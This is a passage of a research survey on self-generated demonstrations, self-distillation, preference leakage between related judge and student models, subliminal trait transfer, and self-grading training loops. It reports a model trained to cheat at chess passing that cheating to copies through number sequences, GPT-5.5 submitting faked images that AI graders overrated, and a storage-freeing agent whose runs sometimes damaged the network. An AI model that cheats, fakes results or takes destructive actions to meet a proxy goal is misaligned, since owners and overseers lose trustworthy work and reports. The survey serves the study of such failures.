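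Testing every possible subset would take too long, so FEEDER compares examples in pairs. If the model answers example B correctly after seeing example A, FEEDER drops B, even if the model could have answered B without A. If neither example helps enough with the other, FEEDER keeps both. In models with up to about 8 billion parameters, this cut the pool by more than 20% while keeping performance about the same. The selection depends on which questions the models get right. They never rate an example or compare their own work with anyone else's, although the paper's title calls them pre-selectors "for themselves".

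### Picking examples for a question

The last step is to choose a few examples from the pool for the question at hand. The usual approach is to retrieve the most similar ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, instead predict whether a set of examples will work:

1. Try random sets. For each training question, the model sees several random sets of examples, with one example per label. The researchers record whether it answers correctly each time.
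2. Train predictors. One small network learns to predict how hard a question is. Others learn to predict whether a particular set of examples will lead the model to answer a particular question correctly.
3. Sample and test. For a new question, the method draws a random set and uses it if the predicted chance of success is high enough. Otherwise it draws again, up to a limit, and then falls back on a random set. It skips this search for questions that it predicts are too hard.

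If a random set succeeds with probability ρ, then K independent sets include at least one that works with probability

1 − (1 − ρ)^K

With ρ = 0.2 and K = 10, the chance that at least one set works is about 89%, so the main difficulty is recognising which one. On five classification datasets, Llama 3 8B averaged 66.4% with no examples, 73.3% with random examples and 77.6% with this method. The predictors learned from the model's own successes and failures, but the examples came from existing labelled datasets.

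### Agents that reuse their own runs

Agents can combine all three steps. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025), GPT-4o-mini attempted training tasks and stored every successful run, a record of its reasoning, its actions and what it observed after each action. On new tasks, it retrieved the most similar runs at each decision. Success rose from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft, a game about combining elements, and from 75% to 79% on a database task.

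The baseline agent had only the 4 to 18 human-provided examples that each database started with. The improved agent had a much larger pool, and its examples probably fitted new tasks better, which alone could explain the gain.

Some successful runs made later attempts worse, because the agent had succeeded despite bad decisions. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore scored each run by what happened when the agent retrieved it:

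usefulness = retrievals during successful tasks ÷ all retrievals

A run that the agent retrieved six times during successful tasks and twice during failed ones scores 6/8 = 0.75. Keeping only the highest-scoring run for each training task raised success on Wordcraft from 64% to 72%. This filter measures usefulness directly, so it would discard an unhelpful run even if the agent would have rated it highly.

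*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the causes. Its GPT-4o agent used simulated apps for chores such as sending emails and making payments, and unit tests checked the results.

| Examples in the prompt | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.1 |
| One hand-written run, the same for every task | 50.6 |
| One of the agent's own runs, chosen at random | 58.9 |
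| The agent's own run on the most similar task | 64.0 |
| Two of the agent's own runs, chosen together to cover the task | 65.8 |

A randomly chosen run beat the hand-written run by 8.3 percentage points, a gain that can't come from a close fit with the task. Choosing a run from a similar task added another 5.1 points. The first gain may not be due to who wrote the run, because the hand-written run was simplified and a real run may show more of what an agent needs to know.

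GPT-4o's runs also helped the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Its task completion rate was 14.3 percentage points higher with two of those runs and short excerpts from others than with the hand-written run. An agent can therefore benefit from runs it didn't produce, although these came from a closely related model.

### What could explain the gains

A model's own examples might help because they fit the question, their format is familiar, someone checked their answers, or the same model wrote them. The evidence on fit is mixed. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to write either relevant or unrelated examples before answering. On GSM8K, it scored 71.5% after relevant problems and 75.3% after questions about biology. On five other reasoning tasks, it averaged slightly higher with relevant examples (63.2%) than with unrelated ones (61.7%).

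One reason may be that relevant problems are harder to solve. When the researchers checked 50 examples of each kind written for MATH, GPT-3.5 had solved 62% of the relevant problems correctly and 86% of the random mathematics problems. They then kept the relevant questions and changed only the answers:

| Answers in the examples | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own | 71.2 | 37.0 |
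| GPT-4's, mostly correct | 75.2 | 44.4 |
| Random numbers | 70.0 | 36.0 |

GPT-3.5 did better with another model's answers than with its own. Qin and colleagues conclude that accuracy is the key factor, but the MATH results don't fully support this. Replacing GPT-3.5's answers with random numbers lowered its score by only one percentage point, while replacing them with GPT-4's, which corrected perhaps a third of them, raised it by 7.4. GPT-4 may also have explained its solutions better, so the experiment can't separate the effects of who wrote the answers, whether they were correct and how well they were explained.

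Examples can seem to improve a model's accuracy when they have only changed the format of its answers. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that common scripts for marking GSM8K take the last number in a response as the answer, which can be wrong when the model has put its answer in a box. Examples teach the model to end its response in the format the script expects. After the researchers corrected the script, recent models usually did as well or better without examples, although some older and smaller models still benefited from them.

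Using solutions written by the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max as examples was also rarely better than using no examples. For Qwen2.5-72B, replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" often made little difference. If a model largely ignores an example's content, it can hardly matter who wrote it. This result applies to mathematics that the models could already do, while agents working with unfamiliar apps clearly used their examples.

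Familiarity might also help by raising a model's confidence in the example answers. In *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) raised a measure of this confidence by adjusting the examples' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model, while keeping the text fixed. One part of the measure is the inverse of perplexity, so an answer with a perplexity of 2 scores 0.5 on that part. On a task about recognising formats, accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.36 for Qwen3-4B but stayed at 0.07 for Gemma 2 2B. Larger gains in confidence tended to go with larger gains in accuracy. A model's own solutions usually have low perplexity for it, so they might have a similar advantage, but the experiment didn't compare a model's own examples with someone else's.

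It remains unclear whether a model learns better from demonstrations because it wrote them itself. *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (2022) found that explanations sampled from Google's PaLM-540B often worked better as demonstrations than human-written ones. This compares a model with people, so it doesn't show whether a model learns better from its own explanations than from another model's.

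### An experiment that isolates authorship

Isolating authorship requires a full grid in which several models write solutions and each model reads every author's solutions:

1. All the models solve the same training questions, and the experimenter keeps only questions that every model solved correctly.
2. The experimenter matches the solutions for length and detail as closely as possible.
3. Each model then answers new test questions after seeing one author's solutions. The example questions and their order stay the same, and only the author changes.
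4. Each model also answers the test questions without examples, to check that the examples matter at all.

The result is a table of accuracies, shown here with invented numbers for two models:

| | Examples by X | Examples by Y |
|---|---|---|
| X answers | 70% | 74% |
| Y answers | 76% | 84% |

The effect of authorship is

own-author advantage = average accuracy with own examples − average accuracy with others' examples

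In the table, this is (70 + 84)/2 − (74 + 76)/2 = 2 percentage points. Y is better at both answering questions and writing examples, but this cancels out because each average includes Y once in each role. X still does better with Y's examples than with its own, because their higher quality outweighs the small advantage of self-written examples.

There seems to be no published grid of this kind for worked solutions. Qin and colleagues filled part of one row by showing GPT-3.5 its own answers and GPT-4's, but the two sets weren't equally correct. Gupta and colleagues filled part of one column by showing GPT-4o's runs to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which helped both. To complete the grid for those two models, they would also have needed to show GPT-4o-mini's runs to both.

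*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) used a similar design to study preferences. Ten models wrote descriptions of themselves, and the researchers put each description in the prompts of other models and of fresh copies of the model that wrote it. They then compared the readers' choices on 110 two-option questions with the writer's original choices, on a scale where 1 means identical. Fresh copies scored 0.979 with no description and 0.918 after reading their own, so the description moved them away from the original choices, though they stayed closer to those choices than other models did. Without the no-description score, the 0.918 might have looked like a benefit of reading their own text. A grid of worked solutions needs its no-example condition for the same reason.

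Even a positive own-author advantage would show only that a model's own examples help it more, not that the model is biased towards them. To test for bias, the experimenter would let each model choose between unlabelled sets of examples and check whether it chooses the set that helps it most. Chae and colleagues found that models have recognisable habits when they select story elements, but no study described here tests whether models choose their own examples when others would help more.

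In the invented table, X would lose four percentage points by choosing its own examples over Y's. If Y made the same mistake just as often when choosing for X, X's examples probably just look more helpful than they are. If X made it more often than Y, that would be evidence that X favours its own work.

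## Choosing training data: the model's own outputs or another's

Unlike demonstrations, training changes a model's parameters, which can weaken skills that the training data don't cover. A developer choosing between a model's own answers and those from another source therefore has to weigh what the model will learn against what it will forget. Researchers call the model in training the student, the source of its answers the teacher, and the process of a model learning from itself self-distillation. Under the definition in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the teacher may be the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different prompt.

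### Why familiar answers change a model less

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to reduce the training loss:

loss = −log p(answer given question)

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the loss is a sum over tokens. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the logarithm of the perplexity. Take two answers of three tokens each:

- A familiar answer, with token probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, has probability 0.504 and a loss of 0.69.
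- An unfamiliar answer, with token probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, has probability 0.006 and a loss of 5.12.

The model gives every possible token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes up the score of each token in the answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. The sum of 1 − p over all tokens is 0.6 for the familiar answer and 2.4 for the unfamiliar one, so the total push is four times as strong for the unfamiliar answer. The model uses the same parameters for other tasks, and a stronger push is more likely to disrupt those tasks.

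Smaller updates can also mean less learning. Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and a developer trains it on its own unfiltered answers. Each A raises A's score by 0.3 units and each B lowers it by 0.7, so the average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The model learns nothing on average unless the developer adds something, such as information the model didn't have when it answered or a filter that removes wrong answers. A filter can only reinforce what the model sometimes gets right. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, five attempts will produce a correct solution only about 5% of the time.

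### Own answers, human answers and a stronger model's

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) tested whether a student model learns better from familiar answers. GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,000 training questions and then paraphrased the answers, which gave two sets with much the same meaning but different perplexity for the student. The students were Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, both small models from 2023. In all 12 comparisons, the student did better after training on the more familiar set, the one with lower perplexity. On algebra problems from MATH, Mistral scored 30.3% after training on GPT-4's more familiar answers (perplexity 2.10) and 23.1% after training on the less familiar ones (4.66). The differences were mostly smaller on ECQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense. The paraphrases may also have been less clear, which would make them worse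 training data for any student.

None of those answers came from the student. For Mistral, Ren and colleagues also compared several sources that included its own answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Mistral's training data | GSM8K | MATH algebra | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 18.5 | 50.4 |
| Human answers | 43.4 | 20.6 | 68.0 |
| Its own correct answers | 44.9 | 25.7 | 58.6 |
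| Its own answers, minimally corrected by GPT-4 | 56.2 | 31.4 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4's answers | 59.7 | 30.2 | 72.2 |

Mistral learned more mathematics from its own answers than from human ones, and it learned the most from GPT-4's. The set of its own answers was smaller because it left out every question that Mistral failed in five attempts. On ECQA, training Mistral on its own answers worked much worse than training it on human answers. The filter on Mistral's answers checked only the final choice, and Ren and colleagues found that many accepted answers rested on unsound reasoning.

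The corrected answers are a useful compromise. They kept most of Mistral's wording and were shorter and lower in perplexity than GPT-4's answers, yet Mistral learned about as much from them as from GPT-4's. The stronger model's corrections apparently mattered more than its style.

Tan, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Can I understand what I create?*, compared a model's own data with other models' data more directly. Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each wrote mathematics problems with answers, people corrected the answers, and each model trained on each set. Llama 3 scored 79.80% on GSM8K after training on its own set, 78.47% after GPT-3.5's and 78.13% after Llama 2's. But GPT-3.5 gained only 0.04 percentage points from its own set, and Llama 2 did slightly better with GPT-3.5's corrected data than with its own. Tan and colleagues conclude that models improve most on their own content, but the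 evidence is weak. Even Llama 3's advantage of 1.3 points is about what chance could produce on a test of that size. The problems also differed between the sets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the answers.

### Learning from its own attempts

More recent methods let the student write the training text while a better-informed teacher corrects it. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model in both roles:

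1. The student reads a question and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, reads the question and an expert's demonstration.
3. At each position in the student's answer, the teacher calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the demonstration.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The demonstration supplies the information that the student lacks, while the text stays on-policy. Qwen2.5-7B chose the right software tool for 42% of requests without a demonstration and for 100% with one. Seeing a demonstration also changed the model's behaviour less than ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations did. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change by KL divergence, the average of log(new probability ÷ original probability) over text from the changed model. The divergence was 0.68 with the demonstration in the prompt and 1.26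 after fine-tuning.

The model also learned new facts through self-distillation. The researchers used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended, so it initially answered none of the questions about them correctly. After self-distillation, it got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs. On questions that depended on the facts only indirectly, it scored 98% after self-distillation and 80% after fine-tuning.

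Who wrote the text only partly explains the improvement. The student learned less when it instead trained on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, even though teacher and student were the same model. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for programming. The student learned less and forgot more when it was fine-tuned on the informed teacher's saved successful answers than when the teacher corrected its fresh attempts. The teacher can see the current student's mistakes in fresh attempts, but not in saved answers.

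Training a model on its own outputs reduces forgetting by varying amounts. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry and then measured its average score on six general tests. The average fell by about 6.6 points after off-policy training and by 4.47 after on-policy training. It fell by only 1.38 points when the student wrote some of the tokens and the informed teacher wrote the rest, and this mixture also gave the best chemistry score. With the newer Qwen3-4B, the general scores barely changed under any method, perhaps because its developers had already trained it heavily for such tests.

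Self-distillation depends on the model's ability to use a demonstration. On science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better at 7 billion parameters and seven points better at 14 billion. It also worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length. Student models sometimes picked up stray phrases such as "Based on the text", although they were given no text. Training took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

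### Selecting data by likelihood

A developer can also look for familiar answers among other models' work. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, propose a method called GRAPE. It collects several answers to each question, calculates the probability that the untrained student gives to each, and keeps the most probable. The answers in their main experiment came from models such as Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-72B, and the researchers removed wrong ones. The table gives average scores on coding and mathematics tests:

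| Student | Most probable answers | Llama-3.1-405B's answers | Original dataset | Answers from a trained copy of the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.3 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.5 | 38.8 | 36.8 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.1 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 42.9 | 45.1 | Not tested |

Familiar answers from other models worked best, ahead of those from the strongest teacher. The student's own answers worked worst, though they were presumably the most familiar. To get these answers, Zhang and colleagues used a copy of the student that had already learned from stronger models, then trained a fresh copy on its answers. They attribute the poor result to a loss of diversity, though additional mistakes in the first copy's answers could also have contributed. Likelihood therefore seems useful for choosing between good answers, but maximising it is a poor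 goal in itself.

The filter also has a built-in preference for what the student would have written. Suppose a question asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 20, and the developer has three correct solutions. The figures are invented:

| Solution | Tokens | Student's perplexity | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the numbers one by one, in the student's usual wording | 100 | 1.5 | 40.5 |
| Adds them one by one, in another model's layout | 60 | 2 | 41.6 |
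| Makes ten pairs that each add up to 21 | 20 | 5 | 32.2 |

If the filter keeps the solution with the lowest perplexity, it selects the student's usual method in its usual wording and discards the pairing method, the only one that would teach the student something new. If it ranks solutions by the probability of the whole answer, without adjusting for length, it keeps the pairing solution, but only because that solution is so short. Zhang and colleagues describe their ranking in terms of the whole answer's probability, so length may have influenced some of their selections.

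When the pool includes the student's own answer, a perplexity filter will usually pick it, even over equally correct answers. Raw self-preference would then be close to 100%, although the student never judged any answer's quality. A judge that favours familiar text would make similar choices without being told to. Reinforcement learning can narrow a model in a related way. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites earlier evidence that it can favour high-probability paths and suppress rare but useful ones. Repeated rounds of self-training could worsen this narrowing.

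A developer who wants familiar data without this loss could group the correct solutions by method, then keep the most familiar solution in each group. The student would see the pairing method in the wording easiest for it to learn from.

### Judges that favour their own students

A student that learns from another model's answers also picks up some of that model's style. If the same model or a relative later judges the student, the score may be too high. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, a different team from the Li and colleagues of the demonstration experiments, describe three kinds of kinship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data:

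- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a fresh copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had pairs of these students compete on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. The two teachers of each pair both acted as judges. For each student,

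own-teacher gain = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) ÷ average win rate from both teachers

The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' gains. If each teacher gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 38%, each student's average is 50% and its gain is 12/50, so the score is 24%. The actual score for GPT-4o and Gemini is 23.6%. A difference in quality between the students can't produce a positive score by itself, because both teachers judge the same answers.

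The score fell as the kinship became more distant:

| Relation between the judge and the source of the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The source learned from the judge, on different prompts | 22.3% |
| The source learned from the judge, on the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, one Mistral model learned from the judge's answers, and a second learned from the first model's answers. The judge favoured the second model almost as much as the first, even though the second was never trained on the judge's own text.

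The score compares two judges, so it can miss a preference they share. If GPT-4o and Llama both gave GPT-4o's student 60% of the wins, the score would be zero, whether that student was better or both judges favored its style. The measured score for GPT-4o and Llama was −0.1%, compared with 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. Li and colleagues treat the first pair as an exception to widespread leakage, but the results could also mean that Gemini's preferences differ from those of the other two models.

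A test with human labels supports the claim that judges make mistakes in their students' favour. GPT-4 compared answers from models related to it, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, with answers from other models. It wrongly preferred the related model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other answer. But the test had no control judges, so an unrelated judge that preferred the same style might have made similar mistakes.

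Style seems to account for part of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were mostly no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, although a small trained classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The judges may therefore respond to traces of their own style without recognising where the answer came from.

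Leakage also depends on how the student learns. The leakage score was 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers for preference training, and −2.7% when it supplied four demonstrations in the prompt. Mixing in answers from humans or other models reduced leakage roughly in proportion to their share of the data, but no share of the teacher's data was clearly small enough to be safe. A developer who trains on one model's data should therefore choose a judge unrelated to that model, which requires knowing where both models' training data came from.

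### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Kinship between teacher and student can also transmit traits that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves owls.
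2. The teacher continues random-looking sequences of numbers, and a filter discards anything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers.
3. A student trains on these numbers, without the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often says owl.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. A simplified version of their mathematical argument explains why a shared start helps. Suppose the teacher is the base model with a small change δ to its parameters. On any text, this changes its outputs by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how each parameter affects each output. A student that starts from the same base and takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error, changes its own parameters by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap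 between the two changes is

δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

So the student can't move away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation based on directions in a model's internal activity. Adding a trait's direction made a model better at predicting a biased teacher's text mainly when the direction and the text came from the same model.

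Researchers then disagreed about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it depends on LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions of change it allows. They found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all the parameters. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and got a different result. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favored cats, the student named cats 87% of the time with a rank-1 add-on and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning could also transmit the trait, but only with far more data.

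The claim that LoRA is required therefore looks wrong, though Nief and colleagues also found that the effect can depend heavily on the prompt. One student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction named wolves 50.4% of the time with that instruction and 12.9% without it. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

Feng and colleagues also increased transfer by penalising changes to the parameters. One of the main reasons to use familiar training data is that it keeps the student close to the base model, but this doesn't protect the student against hidden traits and can make them easier to acquire.

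A shared start isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used versions of Pythia-160M, a very small model, to separate the starting parameters from the order of the original training data. They counted a run as successful if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs (points) |
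|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Traits did pass between different models, but much more weakly than between identical ones. The strongest transfers between different models also often needed so much training that it damaged the student's general language ability. When the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied only its next-token probabilities, traits also passed between different models, and identical models had no consistent advantage. Training a student on its own (on-policy) text therefore doesn't prevent it from acquiring a teacher's traits if the teacher's probabilities guide the training.

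Models can also pass on traits more serious than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a Qwen model so that it cheated at a computer chess game, then trained unaltered copies on number sequences from it. The copies also learned from the altered model's token probabilities, which carry more information than its text alone. They tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another test, a Qwen teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated requests. A Qwen student trained on these answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, but a student based on Nvidia's Nemotron didn't improve. Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens in commercial training.

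A model can even pass on a trait without writing anything. Feng and colleagues describe a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues, logit-linear selection, which picks from an existing set of preferred and rejected answers. For each pair, it calculates

score = (log p(preferred) − log p(rejected), with the instruction) − (the same difference without the instruction)

The instruction might, for example, tell the model to love owls. If the difference is 2.0 with the instruction and 0.5 without it, the score is 1.5. The method keeps the highest-scoring pairs, and a student trained on them can acquire the trait. A developer who uses a model to select from human-written data may therefore pass on some of that model's preferences, even though the model wrote none of the text.

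## Running training loops in which the model grades itself

When a model selects training data once, a bias in its selection affects one batch. In a self-grading loop, the trained model also writes and grades the next batch, so a small bias can build up. A typical loop has five steps:

1. Sample. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. Grade. The same model scores the answers or compares them in pairs.
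3. Keep the winners, sometimes with the losers as examples of what to avoid.
4. Train the model on them.
5. Repeat, with the trained model as both writer and grader.

Yang and colleagues use "self-improvement" more broadly, for any automated loop of this kind, even if a test suite or another model does the grading. The problems below mostly depend on the grader.

### What a loop can amplify

When a model grades only its own answers, a preference for its own work over other models' work doesn't affect which answer wins. If the model adds two points to everything it wrote, three answers that deserve 5, 6 and 7 get 7, 8 and 9, and the best answer still wins.

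The bonus also disappears in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and trains the model according to

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Rewards of 5, 3, 5 and 3 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1, and so do rewards of 7, 5, 7 and 5. If every answer gets a 9, the model learns nothing from the group.

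A model's preference for its own answers still matters if the training loop keeps every answer above a fixed score, because inflated scores let more bad answers through. It also matters if the pool includes answers by people or other models, since the grader may discard their answers even when they are better.

When a model grades a pool of its own answers, the training loop can strengthen a preference for certain kinds of answer, such as long or confident ones. A grader can have such preferences without favouring its own work. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. The judge's character shifted the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. A judge like this would look nearly fair in a test of self-preference but could still push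 a training loop towards the kinds of answer it prefers.

### A toy model of a growing taste

Suppose a share p of a model's answers end with a confident closing line that makes them no better or worse. For each question, the model writes two answers of equal quality and picks a winner. If only one answer has the closing line, that answer wins with probability q. The model then trains on the winners, after which the line is as common in its new answers as it was among the winners.

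Both answers have the trait in p² of the pairs, and exactly one has it in 2p(1 − p). The share of winners with the trait is therefore

new p = p² + 2p(1 − p)q = p + (2q − 1)p(1 − p)

With q = 0.6 and a trait that starts at 20%, the first round adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The share rises to 23.2%, then 26.8%, 30.7% and 34.9%, reaching about 39% after five rounds and 64% after ten. With q = 0.5, the grader doesn't favor the trait, and its share stays at 20% apart from random variation.

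A grader that prefers familiar text may behave differently, because its preference depends on how common a trait already is. At the start, most answers lack the closing line, so an answer without it would be more familiar. If that lowers q to 0.4, the trait falls from 20% to about 8% in five rounds. Such a loop strengthens whatever the model already does most often, much as a perplexity filter does.

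In real loops, training doesn't copy the winners exactly, a trait may affect quality, and q can change from round to round because the grader is also being trained. A trait can also spread without winning any comparisons, as in subliminal learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. In a self-grading loop, a closing line that raises the grade on every question would have this advantage over a trick that works only in geometry.

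### What an outside check changes

Now suppose that tests decide some of the pairs and the model's taste decides the rest. The trait has no effect on the tests, so it wins half of the pairs that they decide. If the tests decide a share c, the trait's overall chance of winning a mixed pair is

effective q = 0.5c + q(1 − c)

The table uses q = 0.6 and a trait that starts at 20%:

| Share of pairs decided by tests | Effective q | After five rounds | After ten rounds |
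|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 39% | 64% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 29% | 40% |
| 90% | 0.51 | 22% | 23% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 20% | 20% |

A partial check only slows the growth of a harmless trait, but it can stop a harmful one. If tests decide half of all pairs and the trait wins 40% of those, while the model decides the other half and the trait wins 60%, the effective q is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, and the trait stops spreading.

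An answer key can only decide a pair in which one answer is right and the other wrong. If each answer is independently right with probability a, that happens in 2a(1 − a) of pairs, which is 50% when a is 0.5 but only 18% when a is 0.9. As a model improves on a fixed set of questions, the key therefore decides fewer pairs, leaving more of them to the model's preferences. A developer can avoid this by choosing at random among the correct answers or by adding harder questions.

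A training loop can go wrong even when it grades solutions only against an answer key. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, had small Qwen2.5 models write ten solutions to each of several thousand medical exam questions and train on the correct ones. Most of the resulting data came from easy questions, and the 7-billion-parameter model found no correct solution to more than 500 questions. Many correct solutions also repeated the same reasoning. A model trained on the most repetitive correct solution to each question was less accurate and wrote more than one trained on randomly chosen correct solutions.

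These solutions pass because only their final answers are checked against the key. Zhong and colleagues add a filter for repetition and recover some failed attempts on hard questions. If a failed solution reached the correct answer partway through and then abandoned it, their method cuts the text at that point and has the model answer from there. Together, the two changes raised average performance by up to 10.9%.

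An outside check can also be the effect of an action. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, gave a Qwen2.5-7B agent access to a simulated computer network and told it to free up storage space. The loop kept only the records of runs that increased the available space, then trained the next version on them. In separate test runs, the version that had learned from all the earlier data freed more space:

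| Version | Average space gained per run |
|---|---|
| 1 (untrained) | 5.2 GB |
| 2 | 18.1 GB |
| 3 | 20.6 GB |
| 7 | 20.2 GB |
| 13 | 25.6 GB |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The later differences are hard to distinguish from noise because each average comes from only three sets of 100 runs.

This design stops self-preference from affecting what the loop keeps, because the model can't free up space just by claiming that it has. But Dodgson and colleagues go too far when they argue that the design also makes it impossible to exploit a proxy, meaning a measure that stands in for the real goal. Free space is a proxy for anything else the owner wants from the computer, and an agent could gain space by deleting files that the owner needs. Some runs did end with the simulated network too damaged to use.

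A separate AI grader may also be unreliable. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports a test by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, on freelance projects such as 3D models and animations. The center calibrated AI graders on older models' work, then had them grade newer models' work. Compared with human graders, the AI graders overstated GPT-5.5's results almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about 2.5 times, though they ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one 3D task, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model file and inspecting its geometry. Training on such grades could reward convincing fakes even if the grader had no self-preference.

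### Early self-rewarding and self-refinement

Self-rewarding training got its name from the 2024 paper *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Yuan and colleagues first used human-written examples to teach Llama 2 70B to answer requests and to grade answers. The model then wrote new requests, answered each one four times and scored every answer out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each request became a pair for direct preference optimization, a training method that makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

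The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% before self-graded training to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The model also became a slightly better grader, with its agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% to 81.7%. The improvement in grading was important because a fixed grader would limit what the model could learn.

The average answer also more than doubled in length. Longer answers may have been more helpful, but a preference for length would also produce this change in the toy model. It's unclear from the win rates which explanation is right, because GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 and also tends to favour long ones. A preference for its own work over other models' work can't explain the change, because all four candidates came from the same model.

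*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied self-refinement, in which a model criticises its answer and rewrites it, without any training. Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, did this repeatedly on tasks such as translation and mathematical reasoning. The researchers measured

self-bias = average of (the model's score for its answer − a reference score for the same answer)

Self-bias grew as the models repeatedly scored and rewrote their own answers. The rewritten answers became more fluent, but the scores the models gave them rose more than their measured quality did. This growth in self-bias was smaller in larger models, and accurate outside feedback also reduced it.

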